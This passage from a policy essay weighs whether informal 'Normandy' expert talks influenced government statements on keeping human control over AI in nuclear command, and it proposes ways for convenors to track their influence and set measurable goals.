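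Neither the US nor the Chinese government publicly credited the Normandy talks. The White House linked the AI commitments to its official dialogue with China on AI, which had included a meeting in Geneva in May 2024. This is only weak evidence that the talks had no influence, because an official who gets an idea from a private meeting with Russians and Chinese may have good reasons not to say so.

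The last question is the most damaging, because the Normandy talks could at most have been one contribution among several. Besides the earlier Western promises and the official Geneva talks, the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University had been running an unofficial US–Chinese dialogue on AI and security since 2019. In September 2024 an international conference in Seoul had also endorsed human control over nuclear decisions, although China did not sign.

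Russia's statement of May 2026 is no better as evidence. It came 17 months after the Normandy talks ended, but only five months after the General Assembly urged nuclear-armed states to publish such policies. Russia voted against that resolution but may still have wanted an answer ready for critics at the NPT conference.

A popular idea will nearly always fail this test, even if the talks did help. Suppose there was an 80 per cent chance that some pair of nuclear powers would affirm human control without the Normandy talks, and an 85 per cent chance with them. Their statement would then be almost no evidence that the talks mattered. An unusual idea provides stronger evidence. If the P5 had a 10 per cent chance of adding AI to their nuclear glossary without the talks and a 30 per cent chance with them, the addition would be three times as likely if the talks had an effect as if they had none.

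Convenors who want to know whether they have influence should therefore track their more specific proposals, such as the glossary or the rule that a warning from AI needs a second source. They could record when each idea first came up, which official received it and how that official replied. They could keep the record private for some years and publish it once it can no longer harm anyone. Keeping the record would take very little effort and would give historians much better evidence than a convenor's memory.

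### Whether experts only repeat their governments

A sceptical official might object that such talks add nothing because the experts who meet in Geneva repeat what their foreign ministries have already published. The Normandy proposal partly supports this objection, since three of the five governments already favoured human control. Readers of a summary that contains only principles every government accepts cannot tell whether the participants debated those principles or just repeated them.

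The objection is weaker where a government has not published its position. Russian experts, for example, were endorsing human judgement in nuclear decisions when Moscow had not clearly promised it. They may have been repeating what they knew officials thought, and that was useful to foreigners who had no other evidence of the official view. A convenor can ask participants to separate what their government has announced, what they believe officials think, and what they would recommend themselves.

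Defenders of the talks also argue that governments need common terms and personal contacts before they can agree on anything. The case for common terms is strong, because governments still disagree about what NC3 and human control mean. Negotiators could lose months if they discovered these differences late, but experts can find many of them in an afternoon by going through a list of systems and asking which ones each country would count.

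The value of contacts is harder to prove, but some participants in UNIDIR's dialogue later took posts in government and research institutes. Rebecca Hersman, an American, became head of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency in 2022. Andrey Baklitskiy, one of the two Russians, later joined UNIDIR's staff. Karim Haggag, an Egyptian, became director of SIPRI in 2025, and Wilfred Wan, one of the organisers, wrote its paper on crises across several domains. People in such positions can call a former colleague in another country to ask what a new weapon or statement means.

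UNIDIR chose people who already had successful careers, so many of them would have reached senior positions without its dialogue. They probably already knew some of the other participants. To show that the meetings mattered, a convenor could ask participants a year later whom they had contacted, about what, and whether they would have known whom to call before the dialogue.

The argument about preparation can also become an excuse. If no result counts as failure, a series of meetings can continue for ten years on the promise that agreement will come later. Convenors could set modest goals they might miss, such as a bilingual list of AI terms within a year, or a named contact in each country's foreign ministry who agrees to read the summaries. A group that missed even these goals would have reason to change its participants or its subject.
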